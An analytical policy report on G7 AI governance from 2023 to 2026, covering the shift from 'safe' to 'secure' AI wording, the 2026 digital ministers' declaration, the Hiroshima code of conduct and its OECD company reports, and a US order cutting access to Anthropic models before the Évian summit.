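In October 2023 the G7 (2023) leaders wrote that they wanted "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems". They repeated the phrase that December, according to a summary by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. Ministers used it throughout the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024) in March, and the leaders used it again in the Apulia communiqué, which the Prime Minister of Canada published. At Kananaskis in 2025, the leaders dropped "safe", moved "secure" to the front and added "responsible".

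| Text | Formula for the AI that members want | Other uses of "safe" or "safety" about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders, October 2023 | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | The name of Britain's AI Safety Summit |
| Ministers, March 2024 | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | Risks to "security and safety" |
| Leaders, June 2024 | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | "Safe, secure and inclusive" tools for poorer countries |
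| Leaders, June 2025 | "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" | Only the title of a 2024 action plan |
| Ministers, May 2026 | "secure, responsible and trustworthy" | Only passages on children online |

The exception in 2025 is only an older title, but in 2026 the G7 digital ministers wrote that generative AI, and chatbots in particular, could undermine children's "well-being and safety". They connected AI with safety when the user was a child, but not when they described AI in general.

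The change is too consistent to be accidental. G7 ministers used the new wording in a December 2025 statement on small firms (G7, 2025), and it remained in use after the presidency passed from Canada to France. At the least, no member that preferred "safe" pushed hard enough to restore it.

The texts do not record who asked for the new formula, so it is harder to say who wanted the word removed. The United States is the obvious candidate, given the hostility to "AI safety" that Kraus describes among Republicans. American usage had changed since 2024, when the United States, under President Joe Biden, introduced the United Nations resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, which the G7 leaders welcomed at Apulia. But Canada's government also had its own reasons for talking less about danger.

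Translations are a further reason for caution. In Canada's French version of the Kananaskis statement, the G7 (2025) leaders call for "une IA sûre, responsable et de confiance". The word *sûre* can mean either "safe" or "secure". In the title of the 2024 action plan, the same document shortens "safe, secure and trustworthy" to "sûre et fiable". A French reader finds *sûre* in both the old formula and the new one, and would hardly notice that a word had been dropped. A Japanese translation of the 2026 G7 declaration likewise translates "secure" as *anzen*, which also means "safe".

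British officials seem to have treated "safe" and "secure" as interchangeable. The ministers' heading in May 2026 was "Promoting Secure AI", but the UK government's page for the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) listed the subject as "AI safety". The government's press release, *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, used the phrase "safe AI growth" in its headline and quoted the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, on "ensuring AI is developed safely and responsibly". The word "secure" appears only in the notes to editors. The government may have wanted to tell a British audience that safety was still on the agenda. But it probably had no strong objection to the new word, since it had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its AI institute a year earlier.

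The formula is also a poor guide to how much the members wrote about danger. Under the heading of "secure" AI, the ministers in 2026 recognised that AI systems may have design flaws, and that malicious people may use them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Most people in the field would call these safety problems. The leaders had used the same three adjectives at Kananaskis without mentioning any of them. The change of formula therefore shows that the members had come to avoid the word "safe" for AI in general, but not that they had stopped worrying about safety. Readers have to judge that concern from the risks the members name and the promises they attach to them.

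### The draft from Kananaskis

POLITICO saw a draft on the Monday of the Kananaskis summit, and its central sentence remained in Tuesday's statement, so the members had settled the emphasis on adoption by Monday. POLITICO's headline, "G7 skirts touchy AI safety discussion", suggests that the draft already avoided safety as well, which makes a last-minute cut of safety language unlikely.

That comparison is limited because the day before publication is late in a negotiation. The draft doesn't show whether an earlier version contained a stronger passage on safety that one member refused, or whether Canada never proposed one.

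A second leak came the same day. Gulf Today's *G7 leaders agree on strategy to protect critical mineral supply* (2025) reported that the leaders had "provisionally agreed" a strategy on critical minerals, but a source said President Trump had not yet approved it. A leader can still reject the wording after sherpas have finished it. Reuters reported that Canada announced six joint statements on Tuesday, including one on minerals and one on AI.

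### The digital ministers' declaration of May 2026

The negotiations of 2026 left more evidence, because France published its aims and French officials talked to reporters. The digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, with Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland as guests. Michael Kratsios, by then President Trump's science adviser, represented the United States. *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the four themes the ministers discussed: secure AI, AI adoption, the resilience and resource efficiency of the digital sector, and the protection of minors online.

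France had put secure AI first, but the opening of the G7 declaration changes the order. The ministers place "particular emphasis" on open AI and on adoption by small firms, which they label priority 2, "while ensuring that AI is secure", which they label priority 1. The numbers are out of sequence, perhaps because someone rearranged the sentence after France numbered its list.

The section on secure AI discusses productivity, public services and medicine before risk. The ministers favoured a "pro-innovation approach" to the dangers they named. They commended the revised system for company reports under the Hiroshima AI Process. They also planned talks with the OECD and members of an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI about how to make risk assessment methods easier to compare. National experts would keep sharing techniques for detecting AI-generated content, and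 France offered a free "meta-detector" that combines several detectors and lets users compare their results.

The declaration omits some of what France wanted. In its press kit, the French government said it was essential for members to recognise that people could use AI-generated content for disinformation. The ministers wrote about content used to "deceive and defraud", which covers fraud more clearly than foreign propaganda. Their predecessors had mentioned disinformation by name in March 2024. France also listed explosives among the weapons that AI might help someone develop, but the ministers left them out. The press kit describes the EU's AI Act as a protective framework that should now spread beyond Europe, but the declaration does not mention the Act.

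American objections may explain why disinformation is not mentioned, since the White House had asked for references to misinformation to be removed from its own guidance on AI risk. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and France had an incentive to ask for more than it expected to get.

The members found it easier to agree on adoption. They approved a shared vocabulary for "open" AI models, which distinguishes degrees of openness. France hoped this would become the first internationally recognised definition of an open-source AI model, and would make it harder for companies to claim openness that their products lack. The ministers worked with the OECD to develop a tool for small firms to assess their readiness for AI. They also recommended guidelines for public bodies that buy AI, and private companies might copy these guidelines.

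The ministers supported seven principles on protecting children, including age checks, parental controls and services designed to be safe from the start. Anne Le Hénanff, France's minister for AI and digital affairs, said the declaration would leave online platforms "no choice but to change their way of working", according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). The wording is milder, as the ministers "note the importance" of action by platforms and governments but create no penalty for a platform that does nothing. Two days earlier, French officials had told reporters that the United States was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players", according to Herrero's *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech* (2026).

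### The dispute over energy and the environment

The same officials said that the environment was the hardest subject, and that the United States would not commit in a joint text to tackling the technology sector's environmental impact. France had made "the resilience and sustainability of the digital sector" one of its four priorities. According to its press kit, digital technology accounts for about 4 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, a share that may reach 7 per cent by 2040, and manufacturing equipment causes nearly 80 per cent of the sector's footprint.

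France therefore wanted the G7 to look beyond electricity. It proposed shared methods for measuring environmental impact over a product's whole life, counting water, metals, electronic waste and pollution as well as energy. It also hoped to persuade the others to support longer-lasting devices and more efficient data centres and AI models.

The section title in the agreed declaration uses "resource efficiency" where France had used "sustainability". The press kit's agenda for the day keeps the French word for sustainability, *durabilité*, but its chapter on the same subject has "performance" in the title. In the declaration, the ministers acknowledged that digital technologies "consume an increasing amount of natural resources and energy". They did not mention climate, emissions, water or pollution, and they used the word "environment" only in phrases such as "digital environments".

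The ministers also made a subtler change to the Kananaskis wording on energy. In 2025 the G7 leaders recognised that increased AI adoption would put pressure on energy grids and "produce negative externalities". The ministers reused much of that sentence in 2026 but left out the externalities. They also added that the pressure would arise "at current energy production levels", which implies that more production would relieve it. Elsewhere in the section, they mention externalities as a possible result of "shortcomings" in energy generation or in the efficient use of resources. In Entman's terms, the ministers changed both the cause, from AI to the supply and management of energy, and the remedy.

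During negotiation, the shared methods France proposed for measuring AI's use of energy and resources became voluntary. The ministers supported "the voluntary sharing of knowledge and best practices" and pointed to an overview of voluntary initiatives by companies and researchers to measure that use.

Other French material moved into separate papers. One of them, a G7 (2026) overview of national practices, includes British work on the sustainability of data centres and their connection to local renewable energy. It carries the name of the French presidency, and in the declaration the ministers only "note" France's efforts on it, which in such texts means little more than acknowledging that the paper exists. They use stronger verbs elsewhere in the declaration, where they "commend" the Hiroshima reporting system and "support" the principles on children.

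The energy passage has two closing square brackets with no opening ones, both in the copy on the Japanese ministry's website and in the G7 (2026) text that the University of Toronto hosts. They are probably left over from drafting. No other section of the declaration has any, which fits the French account of where the members disagreed, but the brackets do not show which words they disputed.

One of the brackets follows a call for "secure, reliable, durable, and affordable" energy. "Durable" means long-lasting in English, but in French it is also the ordinary word for "sustainable". The English edition of Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*, translated from French, has "safe, reliable, sustainable and affordable energy" in a nearly identical passage. The ambiguity would have suited both sides, though the negotiators may not have intended it.

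Le Hénanff conceded that France would have liked to go further on data centres, but told reporters that it would be "highly ambitious" to hope for "very precise, robust actions" from Washington. She praised the American attitude as "constructive" and said that Washington had agreed "to recognise that this subject needed to be discussed". She called this "a huge step" because Washington had not recognised it when the talks began.

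That is a generous description. A year earlier, the United States had accepted the Kananaskis statement, which mentioned negative externalities and promised to "preserve our natural resources". France made progress from the American position at the start of the 2026 talks, but compared with what the G7 had already published, it mostly kept old wording and lost some of it. Le Hénanff herself gave the subject less prominence at home. A few days after the meeting, in an exchange recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *G7 numérique*, she named the work on openness, the tool for companies and the principles on children as strategic gains. She did not mention energy, though she said the list was incomplete.

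### Ways round a missing consensus

A host that cannot get agreement can speak for itself instead of weakening the wording, as Canada did on Ukraine in the G7 chair's summary of 2025 and France did on AI in a chair's statement of October 2026. It can also take on a task alone, as in the May declaration, under which France rather than the group will start discussions on a scientific initiative about children's use of digital services.

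Members can also agree on a sentence that does not apply to all of them. The Kananaskis pledge on funding AI for development covered only "interested" members, so a government that did not want to pay had no reason to block it. Similarly, the leaders promised energy solutions that support "our respective national and international commitments". The word "respective" let the Europeans include their climate targets without asking the United States to share them.

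The members needed wording that allowed for their differences even when they all wrote about "safe" AI. In March 2024 the ministers called safe AI a common goal but added that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members", and the leaders repeated the qualification at Apulia. This allowed the EU to pursue binding law while other members relied more on voluntary codes.

Finally, the governments that agree can sign without the others. France did this when the United States and Britain refused to endorse the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025, and again with the Paris Call of November 2026, which six countries signed. A smaller group can keep stronger wording, but it gives up the main advantage of a G7 text, which is acceptance by the United States, where most of the leading AI developers outside China are based.

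## The Hiroshima AI Process: its code of conduct and company reports

The Hiroshima AI Process produced the G7's most detailed text on the dangers of AI, a code of conduct for companies. G7 members agreed to it in 2023, and since 2025 companies have published reports on how they apply it. The digital ministers commended this reporting system in May 2026.

### From Hiroshima to a finished package

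At Hiroshima in May 2023, G7 leaders asked their ministers to discuss generative AI by the end of the year, with help from the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The leaders' concerns were fairly familiar. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) mentions intellectual property, foreign manipulation of information and responsible use. Concern about AI-assisted weapons arose later, while officials were drafting the code.

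By December the ministers had finished a package with four parts, which Cupać (2025), in *The Gender Code*, describes as the pillars of the process:

- an OECD report on the priority risks, challenges and opportunities of generative AI
- guiding principles for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI
- a code of conduct, with more detailed guidance for the organisations that develop it
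- joint projects to support responsible AI tools and good practice

The leaders published the principles and the code on 30 October 2023. In December the ministers adopted the whole package as the "Comprehensive Policy Framework", and the leaders endorsed it. Seven months is quick for a group that works by consensus. It probably helped that the code is voluntary and leaves most of the work to companies, so a government could endorse it without changing any law.

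### The eleven actions

The code lists eleven actions. Under Action 1, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after they release a system, using independent testers as well as their own staff. One recommended method is red-teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses by attacking a system or trying to make it misbehave.

Action 1 also lists dangers that the tests should look for. One is that AI could "lower barriers to entry" for people who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The list also includes offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, disinformation, and "self-replicating" models, which make copies of themselves. The earlier Charlevoix promise on safety research did not list any dangers.

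Action 2 covers the period after release, when developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse. They can encourage outsiders to report problems, for example by paying rewards.

Three actions concern what developers tell other people. Developers should publish each significant system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses (Action 3). They should share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities, "intended or unintended", with other companies, governments and researchers (Action 4). They should also disclose their policies for governing AI and managing its risks, including their privacy policies (Action 5).

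Action 6 covers security against intruders and disloyal staff. It matters most for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The G7 had therefore addressed model theft two years before Shamir and Khullar found it missing from the Kananaskis statement.

Under Action 7, developers should provide ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks, where technically feasible. Under Action 10, they should help write international technical standards and use them where appropriate. Action 11 covers the quality of data, the personal information in it and the rights of people who own the material.

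The remaining two actions set priorities: research and investment that reduce risks to society, safety and security (Action 8), and AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges, such as climate change, health and education (Action 9).

### How far the code is about safety

In a rough classification, five of the eleven actions mainly address serious harm: testing, monitoring after release, sharing information about incidents, security, and research on risks. Only Action 9 is mainly about benefits. The other five have several purposes. A watermark, for instance, might expose a foreign influence campaign or just tell a customer that a program wrote the reply.

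"Safety-focused" is therefore a fair description, though the code is about managing risks of every size, from copyright and bias to biological weapons. It tells developers not to build or deploy AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. But it leaves each company to decide what counts as substantial, and it sets no test result at which work must stop.

The code also gives less space to inclusion than the Charlevoix vision did. Cupać found no explicit mention of gender in either the Hiroshima principles or the code. The code addresses harmful bias, which can include discrimination against women, but treats it as a product fault rather than a question of who builds AI.

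In Entman's terms, the cause of the problem in the code is how companies build and release their systems, and the remedy is better management by those companies. Unlike the Charlevoix vision, the code contains hardly any promises by governments about their own conduct.

### How a company reports

At first the G7 had no regular way to find out whether companies were following the code. In March 2024 the digital ministers committed to monitoring it, and a working group under Italy's presidency asked the OECD to work out how, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD ran a pilot that summer. It launched the reporting system on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, just before the AI summit in Paris.

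To take part, a company must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions. Participating companies answer a questionnaire. The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven parts, each matched to the relevant actions in the code.

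| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | One thing the company has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | Whether independent experts help to assess risks |
| Managing risks and security | 8 | How it protects unreleased model weights |
| Transparency about AI systems | 5 | Which test results it publishes |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | Whether it reports incidents publicly |
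| Content authentication | 2 | How users can recognise AI-generated content |
| Research on safety and social risks | 4 | What research it pays for |
| Human and global interests | 4 | What it does to increase the benefits of AI |

Only the last part, with four questions, is about benefits, so the questionnaire focuses on risk as heavily as the code does. But it is much less specific about severe dangers. None of the 39 questions mentions weapons or self-replicating models. The OECD instead asks about "unreasonable" or "systemic" risks and lets companies define them, so a company could answer every question without mentioning the worst dangers listed in Action 1.

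Only one question has a fixed yes-or-no answer, and companies can answer the rest at any length. When a company submits the form, it confirms that the information is true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the answers in full under the company's name.

Nobody is responsible for checking the companies' reports. On the page where it publishes them, the OECD warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies send, and that taking part does not certify that a company complies with the code. The process has no penalty for giving a false answer or leaving out an unfavorable fact.

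The OECD studies the reports as a group to find common practices and decide how to improve the questionnaire. It published its first analysis in September 2025. It planned to base the next one on reports received by 1 September 2026, but later moved the date to 15 January 2027.

### A worked example: Anthropic in April 2025

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, filed its first report on 15 April 2025. The opening question is how the company defines and classifies AI risks. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers it with a single sentence that refers readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website.

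More than 30 of the 39 answers in Anthropic's report do little more than refer the reader elsewhere. When asked how it tests whether a model is ready to leave development, Anthropic refers to another section of the hub. It does the same for all eight questions on managing risks and security, including the one about protecting model weights, sometimes adding a link to another of its own pages or documents.

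A few answers are informative. Anthropic wrote that it publishes a system card (a document about a model's abilities and test results) or an addendum with each model release. All staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, when they join. It has also signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. This agreement directly addresses Action 4, but the report gives no example of what the companies have shared.

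A report with little detail does not prove that a company's practices are weak. Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers for the non-profit Future of Life Institute grade AI companies on safety. The institute cited Anthropic's relatively strong transparency as one reason. Anthropic may have seen no point in writing everything out twice. Most of its answers lead to the *Voluntary Commitments* section of its hub, which lists the G7 code beside the promises that companies made at the Seoul AI summit, so the same page serves several audiences.

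But the company can change that page at any time. The page now explains how Anthropic complies with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that California enacted in September 2025, five months after the report. Readers who follow the links today don't see what Anthropic was telling the G7 in April 2025, so they can't easily tell whether its practices have become stronger or weaker since.

OpenAI filed on the same day and wrote far more. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the opening question by describing two stopping points of a kind that the code itself lacks. If a model reaches the "High" capability threshold in a dangerous area, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. If the model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must have them before developing it further.

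OpenAI also reported that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, examined its GPT-4o model before launch. It named chemical, biological and cyber attacks among the risks it considers, although the questionnaire does not mention them. But readers again have to go to the company's system cards for the test results. For example, OpenAI listed "frequency of flagged outputs" as one of its measures without giving the frequency.

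### Who reports and who does not

Nineteen organisations had reported by the end of April 2025, and six more did so by the end of the year, for a total of 25. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports under a revised questionnaire, and four more followed in November. People often compare the 31 with the first 19 rather than with all 25, which overstates the growth. Nine of the 25 had not reported again by late November 2026, including Amazon and two Japanese companies, SoftBank and Preferred Networks.

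| Where the reporting organisations are based | All of 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 7 |
| United States | 7 | 6 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 9 |
| United Kingdom and Italy | 0 | 0 |
| Other countries | 5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **25** | **31** |

Holding the presidency also seems to affect how many of a country's organisations report. No French organisation reported in 2025, but nine did when France held the presidency and the OECD launched the new version in Paris. Japan, which created the process, supplied more than a third of the reports in 2025. Italy commissioned the reporting system during its presidency, but no Italian organisation has used it.

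The new French participants include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelance workers. They are not mainly developers of frontier AI. A preparatory school in South Korea has reported in both rounds. Such organisations can report usefully on using AI responsibly, but few could build a model with the capabilities listed in Action 1, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how much of frontier development the process covers.

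OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both rounds. Several other important developers have not taken part:

- **Meta and xAI**, both American, have published no report in either round.
- **Mistral**, the leading French developer, promised in May 2026 to report but had not done so by late November.
- **Amazon** reported in October 2025 and made the same promise for 2026, also without a new report so far.
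- **Chinese developers**, such as DeepSeek, do not appear, and the rules on location keep out companies based in China.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which has filed a Hiroshima report. With so few companies, and one of them ineligible, this could be partly chance. But it is what one would expect of a voluntary system, since companies have little reason to publish if they don't have much to show. Meta rose to fourth place in the same index without filing a report, which is a reason not to read too much into the pattern.

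Like Mistral and Amazon, many other organisations are late. When the OECD (2026) announced the new version, it listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. About 20 of them had published a report by late November, though others may still do so before the January date.

### What the revision changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, the day before the digital ministers met. It had tested the changes with organisations from seven countries. Model developers, companies that build applications on other people's models, and organisations that only use AI can now each focus on the questions that apply to them. New questions cover AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Companies can also refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them from scratch.

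Another change makes the reports easier to compare. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD can count the ticks, which would be hard to do with free text.

The revision also brought the process closer to the G7's newer interest in AI adoption. The OECD simplified the form so that more small and medium-sized firms would take part. At Kananaskis, G7 leaders had already presented the process as a way for small firms to win their customers' trust. The OECD (2026) still used some of the older language in its press release, which referred to "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI".

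The OECD's warning that it does not check what companies send also applies to the 2026 reports.

### Spreading the code beyond the G7

Japan has worked hard to find supporters for the code outside the G7. In May 2024 it helped start the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that endorse the aims of the process. The Partners' Community consists of companies and international organisations that support the Friends Group's work and encourage developers to report.

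The Friends Group and the number of partners have both grown quickly. Bogen and colleagues counted 57 countries and one region in the group, and 27 partners, in a study published in January 2026. By August the group had 69 countries and the European Union, and by October there were 52 partners, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report on the digital ministers' October meeting.

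A government only has to support the spirit of the process to join. Getting companies to report is evidently harder, since the 31 reports of October 2026 came from just nine countries.

The Hiroshima AI Process Action Plan 2026 followed that March. In their May declaration, the G7 ministers welcomed it alongside the two bodies' initiatives and the entry of more developing countries. This grouping associates the plan with the effort to widen the process rather than with any attempt to make the code stricter.

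The process gives Japan influence it would otherwise lack. In October 2026, the French chair's statement on frontier AI listed the reporting framework among the existing work the G7 could use. As 春夏冬 points out, a new international body would have reopened the question of who designs and leads it, whereas Japan can bring a framework it already runs. At the same meeting, the Japanese communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to use the Friends Group to spread the G7's values. He also spoke of building "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" with poorer countries, again using the older wording.

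### What readers can learn from the reports

The OECD, which runs the reporting system, produced the first large study of the reports. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025) examined 20 reports from the first round and concluded that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. It also found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for risks to society as a whole. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of the companies' own descriptions, and larger firms may look more advanced partly because they can afford staff who write better reports.

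Bogen and colleagues, most of them at the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Brookings Institution, were more critical. They read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed companies, civil society groups and people who had helped design the system. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company, one mainly described particular models, and ten mixed the two, so readers were often comparing different things.

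Most answers were also "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming but seldom gave error rates or test scores that would show whether it worked. Many did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. These problems were partly due to the form of the questions. If the OECD asks whether a company has a privacy policy, it learns only whether one exists.

Another finding fits Anthropic's report well. Some developers under close public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms and relied on links to documents they had already published, even though they had the most to say and the staff to write it. OpenAI wrote long answers, which shows that the others chose to be brief.

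Companies with gaps in their practices have reason to keep the system vague, because clearer reports would make those gaps easier to see. Companies with good practices gain little from reporting if customers cannot tell their reports from weaker ones. Bogen and colleagues note that in earlier interviews with 11 participants, some companies objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework, fewer than half had filed a report.

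The reports may still do some good inside the companies that write them. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* notes that many participants valued the preparation as much as the result, because departments had to agree on terms and on who was responsible for what. This benefit is modest and probably greatest for firms that had never settled these questions before, since a frontier developer with a large safety team has less to learn from the process.

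Critics mainly object that the reports are voluntary and that nobody verifies them. Defenders reply that governments with very different laws could hardly have agreed on anything stronger. The EU has a binding AI Act, the United States rejects international control of AI, and Japan has preferred guidance, but all of them can accept a common set of questions. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the members' AI rules in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* and found them highly compatible, so they see the code as the start of a common framework. Salesforce, an American software company that has reported twice, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that shared reporting makes the rules less fragmented for companies that work in many countries.

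US behaviour supports this reply. In July 2025 the White House criticised vague codes of conduct, but ten months later the Americans joined the other G7 ministers in commending the revised framework. Hardly any other safety work from 2023 has kept such broad support in the G7, and a compulsory system with inspectors would almost certainly have lost it.

But the argument depends on companies giving comparable answers, and in the first round they mostly did not. Habuka and Socol de la Osa finished their article in October 2024, before any company had filed a report, so they could judge only the design. The revised questionnaire is more promising. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents, and that 20 of these have specific ways to identify the risks. Only eight assess the whole arrangement, including the tools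 and data that an agent can reach. Figures like these can show governments where practice is weak, but they rely on what companies say they do, which may differ from what they actually do.

The OECD warns that taking part in Hiroshima reporting is not equivalent to complying with other frameworks, so a company that sells AI in Europe still has to meet the EU's legal requirements separately.

Bogen and colleagues suggest two ways to give the reports more force without making them compulsory. Companies could disclose which parts of their reports an independent auditor has examined, when, and what the auditor found. Governments and large customers could take good reports into account when deciding which AI to buy. In their May 2026 declaration, the G7 ministers praised the reporting framework and endorsed guidelines for public purchases of AI, but they did not connect the two.

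## Security and access to advanced models: the G7 in 2026

The Hiroshima code concerns how companies build and release AI. In June 2026, the G7 leaders faced the separate question of who may use the most capable models after their release. An American order had raised this question three days before their summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, and access became a third concern alongside growth and safety.

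### What France had planned

France began the year by addressing both safety and growth, putting secure AI and AI adoption first among its four subjects for digital ministers. But *G7 France*, a publication about the summit, forecast that the leaders' own meeting would focus on improving AI safety and on strong international governance of AI and quantum technology.

During the French presidency, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group adopted a declaration on threats from AI, the security of telecommunications and small firms, and encryption that can withstand quantum computers, according to CADE's *European Commission welcomes G7 declaration on AI and cybersecurity risks*.

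President Emmanuel Macron had also long sought digital sovereignty, which means relying less on technology that foreign companies and governments control. His government had started making civil servants replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video system. Sovereignty was not one of the four subjects for digital ministers, and the United States was unlikely to welcome its inclusion.

Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, describes two "shocks" that then changed how the leaders saw the subject. The first was Anthropic's release of Mythos, a model built to find flaws in software. A bank can use such a model to find and repair its own weaknesses, but an attacker can use it to find a way in. Kirton writes that Mythos showed the leaders how exposed their armed forces, public services and companies were. The second came from the American government.

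### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish news report. Three days later, the company received a US government letter that Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as an export control directive. Anthropic had to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

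The company switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans, and said it had to do so to ensure compliance. It presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Its other models stayed available.

Kirton calls the order an executive order signed by President Trump, probably confusing it with a separate one, signed shortly before, that set up voluntary safety testing for the largest AI developers. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter to Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

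The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known weaknesses, which the company said other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

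Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders could not judge who was right without the government's evidence. But the company said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts.

The other G7 members cared less about why the order was issued than about whom it covered. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, yet Anthropic's account of the order mentions no exception for allied governments. *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026) says Western allies realised that Washington could cut them off at a moment's notice, "just like everyone else".

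### Lunch with the company heads

The leaders met from 15 to 17 June. The wars in Iran and Ukraine dominated most of the summit, and they discussed AI at a working lunch on the last day. The session's theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to the Associated Press's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, also spoke at the session, and IANS's *G7 Summit* (2026) translates the last part of the session's title as "Efficient Rollout".

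The lunch's title combines caution with speed, but deployment is the goal in both versions. It also includes "safe", a word G7 members had stopped using for AI in general a year earlier, though a host can choose a lunch's title without negotiating the wording.

Kirton counts this as only the second formal session between G7 leaders and business people at a summit. The first was with internet executives at Deauville in 2011, also under a French presidency. France chose the guests so that every G7 country had a company at the table:

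- **United States:** Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the London-based laboratory that Google owns.
- **Other G7 countries:** the heads of Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (United Kingdom).

Trump brought three cabinet members, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had sent Anthropic the letter five days earlier. The company was still negotiating with the administration to have the restrictions lifted.

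Journalists were not in the room, so accounts of the meeting rely on remarks that participants confirmed and on anonymous sources. Two such sources told Nicol-Schwarz (2026) of CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis had both proposed US-led international cooperation on AI. Amodei wanted it to cover "structured access" to frontier models (access on agreed conditions) and trade in chips and critical components that would exclude China. He also asked governments to work together on the use of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence.

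Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed some of the speakers' wording. Amodei told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", meaning that democracies should stay together against authoritarian governments. Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," and proposed an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks.

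The companies were asking for some oversight, but of a kind that would suit them. Kirton had written the day before that a common approach would spare large technology firms from meeting eight different sets of national rules. It would also help them keep their foreign customers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that common standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The reasoning seems to be that Washington would have less reason to block access for a country that tests and protects models as the United States does.

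Prime Minister Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to Nicol-Schwarz's sources. Lehane said other leaders in the room had accepted this too, though he was speaking for a company that wanted it to happen. Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said of AI, "It's both great and could be bad." He added that the United States was ahead of China. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no binding commitments came out of the lunch.

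### What the leaders put in writing

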